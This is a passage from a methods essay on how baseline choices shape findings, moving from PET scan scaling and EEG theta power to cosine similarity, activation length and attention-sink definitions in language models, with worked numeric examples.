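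One of the two methods takes logarithms before subtracting the mean, which makes the unchanged regions in the first row of the table look 8.8% more active instead of 8.7%. It then extracts patterns of regions that vary together. Matthews and colleagues cite Dhawan and colleagues, who argue that this method does not create false increases, but Borghammer and colleagues reported that it did when they applied it to their simulated scans.

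For many uses, it doesn't matter which side moved. In both rows of the table, the cortex is at 90% of the level of the deep regions, before and after scaling. A doctor can use that imbalance to recognise the disease or follow its progress, but a company developing a drug to calm overactive regions needs to know which side moved.

Researchers can at least check whether a result depends on one reference. *Nigral glucose metabolism as a diagnostic marker of neurodegenerative parkinsonian syndromes* measured glucose metabolism in the substantia nigra, the region whose dopamine cells die in Parkinson's disease. The main analysis used a reference that left out most of the brainstem and the regions with the clearest declines. The group differences remained significant when the researchers divided by the signal in white matter and, for Parkinson's patients and healthy people, by the signal in the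 pons. They did not use the pons for two related diseases in which the neighbouring midbrain shrinks.

### Changes that whole-brain scaling hides

Scaling also removes any change shared by the whole brain. If an anaesthetic lowered glucose use by 30% everywhere, the scaled scan would look the same. Mortensen, Gjedde and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Global Mean Normalization on Regional Glucose Metabolism*, looked for such losses in scans from four sites. They compared healthy people resting with their eyes closed to people with their eyes open, people under light sedation, people blind from birth, and patients with disorders of consciousness.

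Without scaling, every condition except blindness changed glucose use across the whole brain. In blind people, the difference was in the visual cortex. With scaling, the global changes disappeared, and smaller regional increases and decreases replaced them. The scaled scans showed increases even in states that researchers generally agree only lower the brain's glucose use.

The unscaled values also needed a baseline, because only one site had taken the blood samples that absolute measurement requires. For each site, Mortensen and colleagues fitted a straight line that matched the scans of its healthy eyes-closed group to published absolute values, then applied that line to everyone else scanned there. This preserves differences between groups at the same site but assumes that healthy people are alike across sites. It could also preserve differences that come from the rest of the body, such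 as how quickly people clear the tracer from their blood.

### How a changing background can imitate a rhythm

The second dispute is about theta, the frequency band from about 4 to 8 Hz. Many EEG studies report that theta power over the front of the head rises after a stimulus, and link the rise to attention, memory or self-control. They usually measure the rise as a percentage or decibel change from the period just before the stimulus.

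Power in this range comes from two sources. One is a true rhythm, which makes a peak in the spectrum. The other is aperiodic activity, the broad background without a rhythm. A simple model of the background is

$$B(f)=\frac{A}{f^{\chi}},$$

where $f$ is the frequency, $A$ sets the overall level and the exponent $\chi$ sets how steeply power falls as frequency rises. Measuring a rhythm by its change from baseline works only if $A$ and $\chi$ stay the same after the stimulus.

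If the exponent rises from 1 to 1.2 while the background at 13 Hz stays the same, the background at every other frequency $f$ is multiplied by $(13/f)^{0.2}$.

| Frequency | Band | Change in the background |
|---|---|---|
| 6 Hz | theta | +17% (0.7 dB) |
| 10 Hz | alpha | +5% (0.2 dB) |
| 20 Hz | beta | −8% (−0.4 dB) |
| 30 Hz | low gamma | −15% (−0.7 dB) |

A researcher who looks at one band at a time could report that theta rose and gamma fell, even though this example contains no rhythms. In the earlier example from Gyurkovics and colleagues, the same rhythm produced different ratios over different backgrounds, whereas here the background changes within a single trial.

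To correct for this, researchers can fit the background separately before and after the stimulus and remove each fit from its own spectrum:

$$(\log P_{\text{after}}-\log B_{\text{after}})-(\log P_{\text{before}}-\log B_{\text{before}}).$$

Here $P$ is the measured power. Rearranging the terms gives the ordinary change in log power minus the change in the fitted background, so the two methods agree exactly when the background stays constant.

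### Children whose theta increase largely vanished

*Revisiting Post-stimulus Theta Activity* applied both methods to recordings of children aged about 8 to 13. In one task, 36 children pressed a button whenever they saw a red disk, heard a tone, or both. In the other, 38 children watched pictures of objects and pressed a button only when a rare shadow version appeared. The study compared the half-second before each stimulus with the half-second after it.

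In both tasks, the background became steeper after the stimulus, with a pivot near 13 Hz. Accounting for this reduced the theta increase by 1.3 dB in the first task and 1.0 dB in the second. No significant theta increase remained anywhere on the scalp for tones or object pictures, and only small patches remained for disks. With the usual method, theta rose 0.9 dB more for the rare targets than for ordinary pictures, a standard finding in such tasks. The correction reduced this difference to 0.3 dB, which was no longer significant.

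The other bands changed in the directions that the pivot predicts. The usual method showed a drop in low gamma after the stimulus. After the correction, gamma rose in some conditions of the first task and did not change in the second. The well-known drop in alpha remained, which shows that the correction doesn't simply erase every effect. In the first task, the drop became about half a decibel larger because the rising background had partly hidden it. This enlargement was less reliable than the drop itself. After the researchers subtracted the average response to the stimulus, the correction made the alpha drop smaller in the second task.

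That average response, the ERP, could also produce false theta, because a brief wave contains many frequencies. Subtracting it reduced the theta increase under the usual method. It also weakened the steepening of the background but did not eliminate it, so the ERP explains only part of that change.

These results cast doubt on whether most of the increase should be called a "theta rhythm", although, according to the study, a smooth spectrum may still contain short bursts of rhythm. The background activity in the children's brains did respond to the stimulus, and children with a flatter background before it tended to react faster.

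### Adults whose theta differences held up

*Oscillatory and Aperiodic Contributions to EEG Event‐Related Time‐Frequency Metrics During Cognitive Control* (Rawls and Sponheim, 2025) reports a different result for theta. It was a registered report, so reviewers assessed the plan before the analysis began. The recordings came from American military veterans doing two tasks. In one, 64 veterans reported the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows beside it, which sometimes pointed the other way. In the other, 44 veterans gambled for points.

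Rawls and Sponheim separated peaks from background every 100 milliseconds. The theta peak over the front of the head was clearly larger when the arrows conflicted than when they agreed, and larger after losses than after gains. They had subtracted the ERP first, but the main results were the same without the subtraction.

The background changed too. It was stronger when the arrows agreed than when they conflicted, and stronger after losses than after gains. Baseline correction did not remove these changes, and corrected power in several bands remained strongly correlated with aperiodic activity. At the centre of the head, corrected power below 4 Hz followed the background more closely than it followed any rhythm. So the registered report supports the usual interpretation of frontal theta in these two tasks but contradicts the assumption behind baseline correction.

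Several differences between the studies could explain why theta remained in one and mostly disappeared in the other. The veterans were adults, and the arrow task creates a conflict that pressing a button for a red disk does not. The main theta tests also made different comparisons. Rawls and Sponheim compared two kinds of trial after the stimulus, so any background change common to both cancels out. The study of children mostly compared the time after a stimulus with the time before it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the study of children also compared trials with rare and ordinary pictures, and that theta difference shrank too.

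The correction may also introduce errors. Both studies used half-second windows, which cannot separate frequencies less than about 2 Hz apart. Theta then covers about three frequency points near the lower end of the fitted range, and a broad or low-frequency peak can be misfitted as a steeper background. Applying both groups' methods to both sets of recordings would show how much of the disagreement comes from the analysis.

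### Two baselines that agree because they share an assumption

In *Modulation of aperiodic EEG activity provides sensitive index of cognitive state changes*, Frelih, Matkovič and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choice between subtracting the baseline and dividing by it matters. They recorded EEG from 57 middle-aged and older adults who watched a stream of letters or positions. In the harder condition, they had to say whether each item matched the one two steps earlier. Low-frequency power, including theta, rose after each item, while alpha and beta power fell. This pattern was the same with either baseline method.

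This agreement adds little evidence that the theta increase is real. When the baseline is positive, subtraction and division always give the same answer about whether a signal rose or fell, apart from the effects of averaging noisy trials. Both also take the baseline from before the stimulus and treat any later change as a change in the signal of interest, so if the background moves, both are wrong in the same direction.

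When Frelih and colleagues separated peaks from background, the changes in alpha and beta remained, but the low-frequency increase did not appear in the peaks. Only a few participants had a clear theta peak. The size of the baseline-corrected increase varied with the slope and level of the background instead.

Reviewers asked whether this second method might miss slow peaks, and simulations by Frelih and colleagues confirmed that it could count a peak around 3 Hz as background. They therefore added a third measure, which tests how regularly a wave keeps its timing, regardless of its strength. It also showed no strong low-frequency rhythm. This agreement is more informative because the fit could miss a weak or badly placed peak, whereas the timing measure doesn't depend on fitting a background.

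The main pattern reappeared in two other datasets. In one, which used a different memory task, about a third of the participants had a peak in the theta range, although half of those peaks were at 7 to 8 Hz and may have been slow alpha. So some people seem to have a theta rhythm during memory tasks, even if it doesn't explain the average increase.

Before counting how many baselines support a result, it helps to list what each one needs to be true.

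| Comparison | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Scan divided by the whole-brain mean | The disease doesn't change the mean |
| Logarithm of the scan minus its mean | The disease doesn't change the mean of the logarithms |
| Scan divided by the cerebellum, pons or white matter | The disease spares that region |
| Absolute glucose use, with blood samples | The measurement is well calibrated and the groups are large enough |
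| Power after a stimulus, minus or divided by power before it | The background stays constant |
| Power after removing a fitted background | The background has the fitted shape and the fit doesn't absorb real peaks |
| Regularity of a wave's timing | A real rhythm keeps steady timing for long enough to detect |

The first two rows count as roughly one piece of evidence, as do the two versions of the comparison with pre-stimulus power. Likewise, an interpretability researcher who finds that a projection rises over a conversation, both when subtracting its turn 1 value and when dividing by it, has made only one comparison. If projections onto many unrelated directions rise in the same way, both versions will show an increase that has nothing to do with the direction under study. The researcher could check for this by measuring some of those other directions, but not by adding a third way of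 comparing with turn 1.

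## Measurements across layers: similarity and activation size

Unrelated directions can show whether a rise in a projection has anything to do with the direction under study. Unrelated words do the same job when researchers measure how similar two activations are at each layer, for example to find out whether a model represents "bank" in the same way in two sentences. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

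$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

where $\lVert u\rVert$ is the length of the vector $u$. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

In most language models, activations tend to point in similar directions, which is called anisotropy. Zero is therefore not a natural baseline for cosine similarity, because even unrelated tokens can have similar activations. Suppose two unrelated tokens have the activations (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99, because they share a large first number, and it would be 0 without that number.

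### A baseline from random words

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, studied how much context changes a word's activation in three early language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. The study used three measures:

- Self-similarity is the average cosine similarity between activations of the same word in different sentences.
- Intra-sentence similarity is the average cosine similarity between each word in a sentence and the mean of all its words.
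- Maximum explainable variance is the share of the variation in a word's activations that lies along a single direction. If it is high, one fixed vector per word would do almost as well.

For each layer, Ethayarajh computed the average similarity between randomly sampled words and subtracted this baseline from each word's self-similarity. In GPT-2, the baseline was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in layer 12. If the baseline were 0.99, a self-similarity of 0.95 would mean that a word's occurrences are less similar to each other than random words are.

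Several findings depended on subtracting the baseline. In most layers of GPT-2, words from the same sentence were similar, but no more so than random words, so the adjusted value was close to 0. A single direction explained about 30% of the variation in a word's GPT-2 activations before the adjustment and less than 5% after it. Adjusted self-similarity fell with depth in all three models and almost reached 0 in GPT-2's last layer. The raw value there must have been close to 1, because even random words were that similar. Without the baseline, context would have seemed to matter very little.

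A made-up pair of layers shows how the two readings come apart.

| | Lower layer | Higher layer |
|---|---|---|
| Same word in different sentences | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Random words | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Difference | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Largest possible difference | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Difference as a fraction of the largest possible | 0.57 | 0.50 |

Raw similarity rises while adjusted similarity falls. But cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so adjusted similarity, which is raw similarity minus the baseline, can't exceed 0.10 in the higher layer, no matter how well that layer preserves the word's identity. As a fraction of its maximum possible value, adjusted similarity falls only slightly.

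This fraction has a geometric meaning. If all vectors have length one, the average similarity $b$ of random pairs equals the squared length of the mean vector. Subtracting the mean vector from every activation lowers the average product of same-word pairs from $s$ to $s-b$, but it also lowers the average squared length from 1 to $1-b$. The similarity that remains is therefore roughly

$$\frac{s-b}{1-b}.$$

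Subtracting the random baseline gives only the numerator. Part of the steep fall in GPT-2's last layers may come from this ceiling.

### A few dimensions produce most of the similarity

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term, $u_iv_i/(\lVert u\rVert\lVert v\rVert)$, for each dimension $i$ of the vectors $u$ and $v$. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The four models they tested use 768-dimensional vectors.

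| Model and layer | Average random similarity | Share from the largest dimension | Share from the largest three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

When they removed the five largest contributors, average random similarity did not exceed 0.25 in any layer of any model. They then repeated part of Ethayarajh's analysis and found that self-similarity stayed high in every layer. This suggests that word identity persists with depth, whereas Ethayarajh's correction suggests that it fades.

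These dimensions also affected which pairs looked alike. In XLNet's last layer, similarity computed without the largest dimension explained less than 3% of the variation in the original scores. Yet setting the dominant dimensions to zero in the last layer of XLNet or GPT-2 barely changed the model's predictions, so cosine similarity there mostly reflected dimensions the model hardly used.

Timkey and van Schijndel's preferred remedy is to standardise each dimension:

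$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of dimension $i$ over many tokens. They tested it on word pairs that people had rated for similarity. Agreement with the ratings improved in almost every layer, and the last layers did about as well as the middle ones. Before the correction, the last layers had seemed to represent meaning much worse.

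### Subtracting an average similarity is not standardising

Subtracting the average similarity of random pairs shifts every similarity score in a layer by the same amount, so it can't change which pairs are most alike. Standardising can reorder the pairs because it changes the vectors themselves.

Suppose a layer has three dimensions that vary independently. The first is 10 for half of all tokens and 2 for the other half, regardless of meaning. The other two are each 1 or −1 equally often. "Cat" is (10, 1, 1), "kitten" is (2, 1, 1) and "invoice" is (10, −1, −1).

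| Correction | Cat and kitten | Cat and invoice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Subtract the average random similarity, 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Subtract each dimension's mean | −0.78 | 0.78 |
| Standardise each dimension | 0.33 | −0.33 |

Only standardising makes "cat" more similar to "kitten" than to "invoice". Subtracting the means removes the large constant part of the first dimension but leaves its large variation, which then determines the result. Timkey and van Schijndel found the same problem in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where subtracting the mean alone did not help.

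Subtracting the means brings the average random similarity in this example to exactly 0, but most of the variation still lies along one dimension. In *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) grouped GPT-2's activations into clusters and subtracted each cluster's mean, and found that the activations still lay close to a line. Activations can therefore be spread unevenly even when their random similarity is near 0.

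Standardising also has drawbacks. It gives every dimension equal weight, so it amplifies noise in dimensions that hardly vary, and the result depends on the text used to compute the means and standard deviations.

### Longer vectors in deeper layers

Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, but projections and distances don't. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) found that residual stream vectors grew by a factor of 4.3 across the layers it analysed in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. The growth depends on the model's design. In *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), controlling how each layer adds its output made the vectors about 120 times shorter than those of a standard model in one comparison.

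A projection onto a direction $u$ of length one is the vector's length times a cosine:

$$h\cdot u=\lVert h\rVert\cos(h,u).$$

If an activation's length grows from 100 to 440 while its cosine with a feature direction falls from 0.10 to 0.05, its projection onto that direction rises from 10 to 22. A researcher who measures the projection could report that the feature gets stronger with depth, while one who measures the cosine could report that it gets weaker. Distances between activations also depend on their length. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last tokens of different prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. The activations moved apart over the layers mainly because they got longer, and their average cosine similarity hardly changed.

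Which version to report depends on the question. The raw projection shows the layers' cumulative contribution. Dividing it by the vector's length gives a value closer to what the next component receives, because current models typically rescale each vector to a standard length before every attention or MLP step. Even then, equal values in two layers may have different effects, because the model multiplies each dimension by a learned weight after rescaling. *LayerRoPE* (2026) found that these weights change systematically with depth in 16 language models.

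Within a single layer, the choice usually matters less. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that activation length varied little between prompts in seven models.

### One extreme token can distort a layer's average

The activation vectors of tokens in the same prompt can differ enormously in length. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces extreme activations in Llama and Qwen models, where a few dimensions of a few tokens reach values orders of magnitude above normal. One or two early attention or MLP steps add these values, which persist through the middle layers until one or a few late steps cancel them. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 such steps, step 14 adds the values and steps 70 and 72 cancel them. The affected token is usually the first in the prompt, which is often also an attention sink.

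Suppose a text has 100 tokens. In an early layer, every token's activation vector has length 10. In a middle layer, the first token's vector has length 2,000 and the others have length 20. In a late layer, they all have length 40. A researcher measures a projection on one of the ordinary tokens and divides it by a typical length for the layer, such as the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared length.

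| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length | 10 | 39.8 | 40 |
| Median length | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Root mean square length | 10 | 201 | 40 |
| Projection | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Projection divided by mean | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| Projection divided by median | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Projection divided by root mean square | 0.10 | 0.015 | 0.15 |

The raw projection rises across all the layers. Dividing it by the median activation length gives a rise and then a plateau, while dividing by the mean produces a dip and dividing by the root mean square produces a much deeper one. The first token causes both dips, although the projection comes from a different token. If the researcher leaves out the first token, all three methods show a rise and then a plateau. Dividing each token's activation by its own length, as the model does, also avoids the problem.

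An extreme token can make a whole layer look anisotropic. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, measured anisotropy as the share of the activations' total squared length that lies along the strongest direction. They proved that this share is at least

$$\frac{M}{M+R},$$

where $M$ is the squared length of the first token and $R$ is the sum of the squared lengths of the others. In the middle layer of the example, this is 4,000,000/4,039,600, or 99%, whatever directions the other 99 tokens point in.

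In Llama 3 8B, the group removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token, which kept that token's activation vector at most twice as long as the others. Entropy, which measures how evenly activations spread over directions, then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. Unlike leaving the token out of the analysis, this experiment changes the model's computation.

Gemma 7B reaches a similar imbalance in a different way. Its first token's activation vector is long from the start, while the other tokens' vectors shrink and later grow again. A plot of the first token's vector length divided by the layer median would hide this difference, just as scaled PET scans can't show which part of the brain changed.

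Removing outliers doesn't always change a trend. *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (2025) corrects an earlier version that had counted the special tokens at the ends of sequences. Without them, the activations filled more dimensions, but the pattern of expansion followed by contraction remained.

### Older findings in current models

High random similarity is still common, but it doesn't always increase towards the last layer as it generally did in Ethayarajh's models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) measured random similarity in 21 models. In Qwen3, SmolLM3 and two older families, it rose quickly, typically stayed above 0.85 through the middle layers and dropped sharply in the last two. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* found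 that it stayed near 0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and near 0.8 in Pythia 6.9B. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that it rose towards the last layers in most of the Llama models it tested.

Some of this disagreement may come from the measurements. A final normalisation step alters the last layer drastically, so *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* leaves that layer out of most of its plots. The choice of token pairs also matters. The paper notes that another group found similarity rising with depth in Llama, but that group compared tokens from the same prompt, which influence one another. Random pairs from different prompts are therefore a poor baseline for two words in one prompt, unless the researcher wants to measure the influence of the shared prompt.

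Dominant dimensions still distort cosine similarity in some newer models. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 models, including Qwen2.5-7B, on sentence pairs with known labels. In the nine models where one dimension held more than 1% of the variance, similarity scores based on the rank order of the dimensions correlated better with the labels than cosine similarity did, by 0.053. In the other ten, no alternative meaningfully improved on cosine similarity. Removing the dominant directions largely eliminated the rank-based advantage, while rescaling all vectors to length one barely affected it.

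Estimates of these dimensions' dominance vary widely. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest dimension accounted for about 9% of the variance on average. Holmström and colleagues found that two directions accounted for at least 98% in some layers of Qwen3 and SmolLM3. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a direction can combine many dimensions and a few tokens with very large activations could produce the higher figure. But those two directions carried almost no information about a token's language, while a simple classifier could identify the language from the remaining directions with 96 to 99% accuracy. A method that kept only the two strongest directions would wrongly suggest that the model had merged its representations of different languages.

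The finding that models hardly use their dominant dimensions doesn't hold generally. According to *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026), setting the extreme, nearly constant values in current models to zero destroys the models, but removing only the values' small variation around the mean is harmless. Subtracting such a constant can make a similarity measure more informative even though the model needs the constant to work.

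The baseline also has to match the quantity under study. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) looked for cases where a layer partly reverses what the previous layer added to a Llama model's residual stream. Its baseline was the cosine similarity between additions to different tokens, which averaged −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.033. The paper could therefore treat values below −0.1, about three standard deviations below that average, as unusual. Whole activations would have given the wrong baseline because they include everything that earlier layers added.

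Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting average random similarity and the number of directions that hold most of the variance alongside any similarity score. Neither number measures whether a layer matters to the model's answers. When earlier work removed the layers of Llama 3 8B that changed the cosine similarity least, performance on reasoning questions fell quickly. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) instead chose which layers to remove by how much accuracy fell without them. The model then kept more than 75% accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, after losing 22% of its layers.

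## Measurements of attention sinks in trained models

The first token, whose extreme activations can distort a layer's average, usually also receives a large share of the attention. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), which named the phenomenon, averaged attention over 256 texts of 4,096 tokens each. In all but the two lowest layers, the last token often gave more than half of its attention to the first. That share is high against any baseline, but whether a weaker concentration of attention counts as a sink depends on the definition, and researchers use at least six.

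### Six definitions and their baselines

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, begin with the average attention that a head gives to token $j$ in a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\bar a_j=\frac{1}{T-j+1}\sum_{i=j}^{T}a_{ij}.$$

The sum starts at $j$ because earlier positions can't attend to token $j$, a restriction called causal masking. A head has a sink at the first token if $\bar a_1$ is above 0.3, and a model's score is the percentage of its heads that have one. Llama 3 8B scored 99%, Llama 2 7B 92% and GPT2-XL 77%. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to find the best threshold. They chose 0.3 because it is strict but less sensitive to text length than higher values. They advise comparing models at one fixed length, such as 64 tokens, because scores still tend to fall in longer texts.

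*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) credits the same group with a slightly different measure, the percentage of positions that give a token more than 0.2 of their attention. The two measures can disagree. For example, suppose every position in one head gives the first token 0.25 of its attention, while in another head 40% of positions give it 0.9 and the rest give it none. The first token's average attention is 0.25 in the first head and 0.36 in the second, so only the second head passes the 0.3 threshold. But the percentage of positions above 0.2 is higher in the first head, at 100% compared with 40%.

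Other researchers report the mean attention to the first token over all heads and layers, without applying a threshold. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) calls this "sink mass", and *Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "sink ratio".

In their survey, Su and colleagues add up the attention that a token receives from all positions. They count the token as an attention sink if this total exceeds a large multiple, such as 1,000, of the average token's total and the token carries little information.

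In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) study vision-language models, which turn an image into tokens and process them together with text. For each image token $j$, they measure $r_j$, the token's share of the question's attention to the image. They call a token a sink if $r_j$ is at least 100 times the uniform share, $1/n$ for $n$ image tokens, and the token lies outside the object the question asks about.

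Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, count a token as a sink only if every position in a chosen set gives the token at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention. They also use a test that involves the token's value vector, which is the information it passes on through a head. The head's output is the average of all the value vectors, weighted by attention, so a token with a tiny value vector can receive most of the attention and contribute almost nothing to the output.

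| Definition | Formula | Implied baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of heads above a threshold | $\bar a_j>0.3$ within a head | A fixed number, whatever the length |
| Mean attention | $\bar a_1$, averaged over heads and layers | Zero |
| Multiple of the average token | $\sum_i a_{ij}>1000\times$ the average of this sum over all tokens | The average token in the same text |
| Multiple of the uniform share | $n\,r_j\ge 100$ | An even spread over the image tokens |
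| Near-total attention | $a_{ij}\ge 1-\epsilon$ for every $i$ in a chosen set | All the attention a position has |
| High attention and a small value vector | large $\bar a_j$ and $\lVert v_j\rVert<0.2\times$ a typical length | The value vectors of other tokens |

### One sink at three text lengths

The gap between these baselines grows as a text gets longer. In the next table, every position after the first gives 30% of its attention to the first token, whatever the length. All the figures are recalculated from the definitions, not measured.

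| | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean attention to the first token | 0.307 | 0.301 | 0.300 |
| Head passes the 0.3 threshold | yes | yes | yes |
| Enrichment, last position only | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Enrichment, averaged over all positions | 6 | 40 | 307 |
| Total attention, as a multiple of the average token's | 31 | 301 | 3,001 |
| Token passes the 1,000-fold test | no | no | yes |
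| Token passes the near-total test with ε = 0.1 | no | no | no |

The mean is slightly above 0.3 because the first token can attend only to itself.

The two rows for enrichment (attention share divided by uniform share) differ because early positions have few tokens to choose from. The last position sees all $T$ tokens, so its uniform share is $1/T$. But a head without preferences gives the first token everything from position 1, half from position 2 and a third from position 3. Averaged over all positions, the uniform share is

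$$\frac{1}{T}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1T\right)=\frac{H_T}{T},$$

where $H_T$ is the harmonic number of $T$. This gives 0.052, 0.0075 and 0.00098 for the three lengths.

The average-token baseline is always 1, because the attention weights from each position sum to 1 and the $T$ tokens receive $T$ in total. "A thousand times the average" therefore means a total above 1,000, which no token can reach in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer.

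Researchers can easily pair a measure with the wrong baseline. Rizwan and colleagues average over all positions except the first but take $1/T$ as the even split, so they conclude that a mean of 0.5 at 160 tokens is roughly eighty times an even split. Recalculation shows that a head that spreads its attention evenly would average 0.029 on their measure, which makes 0.5 about 17 times as much. The error doesn't affect comparisons between models at the same length.

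Which figure to report depends on the question. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show that a sink with a value vector near zero works like a volume control. If $a_{\text{sink}}$ is the attention on the sink, the head's output is approximately

$$(1-a_{\text{sink}})\sum_{j\ne\text{sink}}\tilde a_j v_j,$$

where $\tilde a_j$ are the other weights, rescaled to sum to one. A 30% sink turns the head down to 70%, at 100 tokens as at 10,000. For a researcher who wants to know how much the head contributes, zero is the right baseline and the growth in enrichment is irrelevant.

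The raw share is less useful for showing how strongly a head prefers the first token, because it can stay flat as the context grows while the preference gets much stronger. At 100 tokens, a 30% share means the first token gets about 42 times the weight of the average other token. For the share to stay at 30%, that ratio has to rise to about 430 at 1,000 tokens and 4,300 at 10,000. If the ratio stayed at 42, the share would fall to 4% and then 0.4%.

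### Short texts in which even attention passes the test

A fixed threshold is stricter for longer texts. At Gu and colleagues' standard length of 64 tokens, a threshold of 0.3 is about four times the average uniform share of 0.074. At 4,096 tokens, it is about 138 times the average uniform share.

In very short texts, the threshold can lie below the uniform share. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, gave five models texts made of one repeated token. At a threshold of 0.2, between 75% and 96% of heads had a "sink" at the first token with 16 copies, but fewer than 1% did with 32. Kiya and colleagues explain that weights are higher in short texts, so normal fluctuations easily cross the threshold, and they call for measures that take length into account. A recalculation gives an average uniform share of 0.211 for 16 tokens and 0.127 for 32, so even without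 fluctuations, a head that spreads its attention evenly would pass the threshold with 16 tokens but not with 32.

With a threshold of 0.3, the false sinks disappear at both lengths. The broader finding about repeated tokens holds under more than one definition. Gu and colleagues' score dropped to 0% for Mistral and Llama models but stayed at 62% for GPT2-XL. Fu, Song and colleagues saw the same contrast in attention-weight maps. GPT-2 adds position information to each token's vector, so identical tokens still have different vectors, while Llama 2 uses position only when it computes attention.

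The threshold also matters for ordinary text. Most tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, can put a special marker at the start. With that marker, 98% of the heads in Mistral 7B had a sink at the first token. Kiya and colleagues then left it out:

| Model, without the start marker | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93% | 93% | 92% |
| Qwen2 7B | 87% | 82% | 74% |
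| Mistral 7B | 23% | 3% | 0.3% |

Llama 2 has a sink at the first token under any of these thresholds. In Mistral, about a fifth of the heads place between 0.2 and 0.3 of their attention on the first token, roughly three to four times the uniform share at this length. Whether these heads have a weak sink or none depends on the definition used.

Text length can also affect whether sinks form, since Sun and colleagues found far fewer of them when they trained models only on predictions late in the text.

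### A valley across layers, and the sinks that appear in it

The average share of attention that a model's layers give to the first token is a poor guide to individual layers. Rizwan and colleagues cite a measurement by Qiu and colleagues in a model with 15 billion parameters, where the average across layers was 46.7% but one layer reached 83%.

*On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) plots attention to the first token at each layer of DeepSeek-14B as the model processes long solutions to competition mathematics problems. This attention fell to a low point in the middle layers and then recovered.

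The valley appears whether researchers report the raw share or enrichment, because every layer processes the same text and so has the same uniform share. Counting heads above a threshold could hide the valley, however. If every head dropped from 0.8 to 0.4 and then recovered, all of them would pass the 0.3 test in every layer. This possibility is an inference, since Wong and colleagues report only the average over heads.

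At the bottom of the valley, other tokens start to act as sinks. In one text, the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 behaved normally up to layer 22. An MLP in that layer then turned their vectors towards the first token's vector and made them far longer than those of ordinary tokens. Their keys and values became unusually short. Wong and colleagues call these secondary sinks. They mostly occur on uninformative tokens, draw less attention than the first token and last for 2 to 22 layers. The longer the vector the MLP produces, the stronger the sink and the longer it lasts.

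Secondary sinks in DeepSeek-14B stand out in attention, in direction and in the length of their value vectors, so their existence there doesn't depend on a single definition. It is less certain how widespread they are. Wong and colleagues first located sinks by their attention in three models. These tokens' vectors pointed almost the same way as the first token's, so they then counted any token whose cosine similarity to the first token exceeded 0.95. Using that rule on 11 model families, they found secondary sinks in six Qwen and QwQ families but not in Llama 3.1, Phi-4 or CodeLlama. Presumably, a token in those last three that drew heavy attention but pointed in a different direction would not have been counted.

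Comparisons of strength also need a baseline for position. Wong and colleagues average a token's attention only over the positions that can see it, as Gu and colleagues do. For token $j$, the average uniform share is then

$$\frac{H_T-H_{j-1}}{T-j+1}.$$

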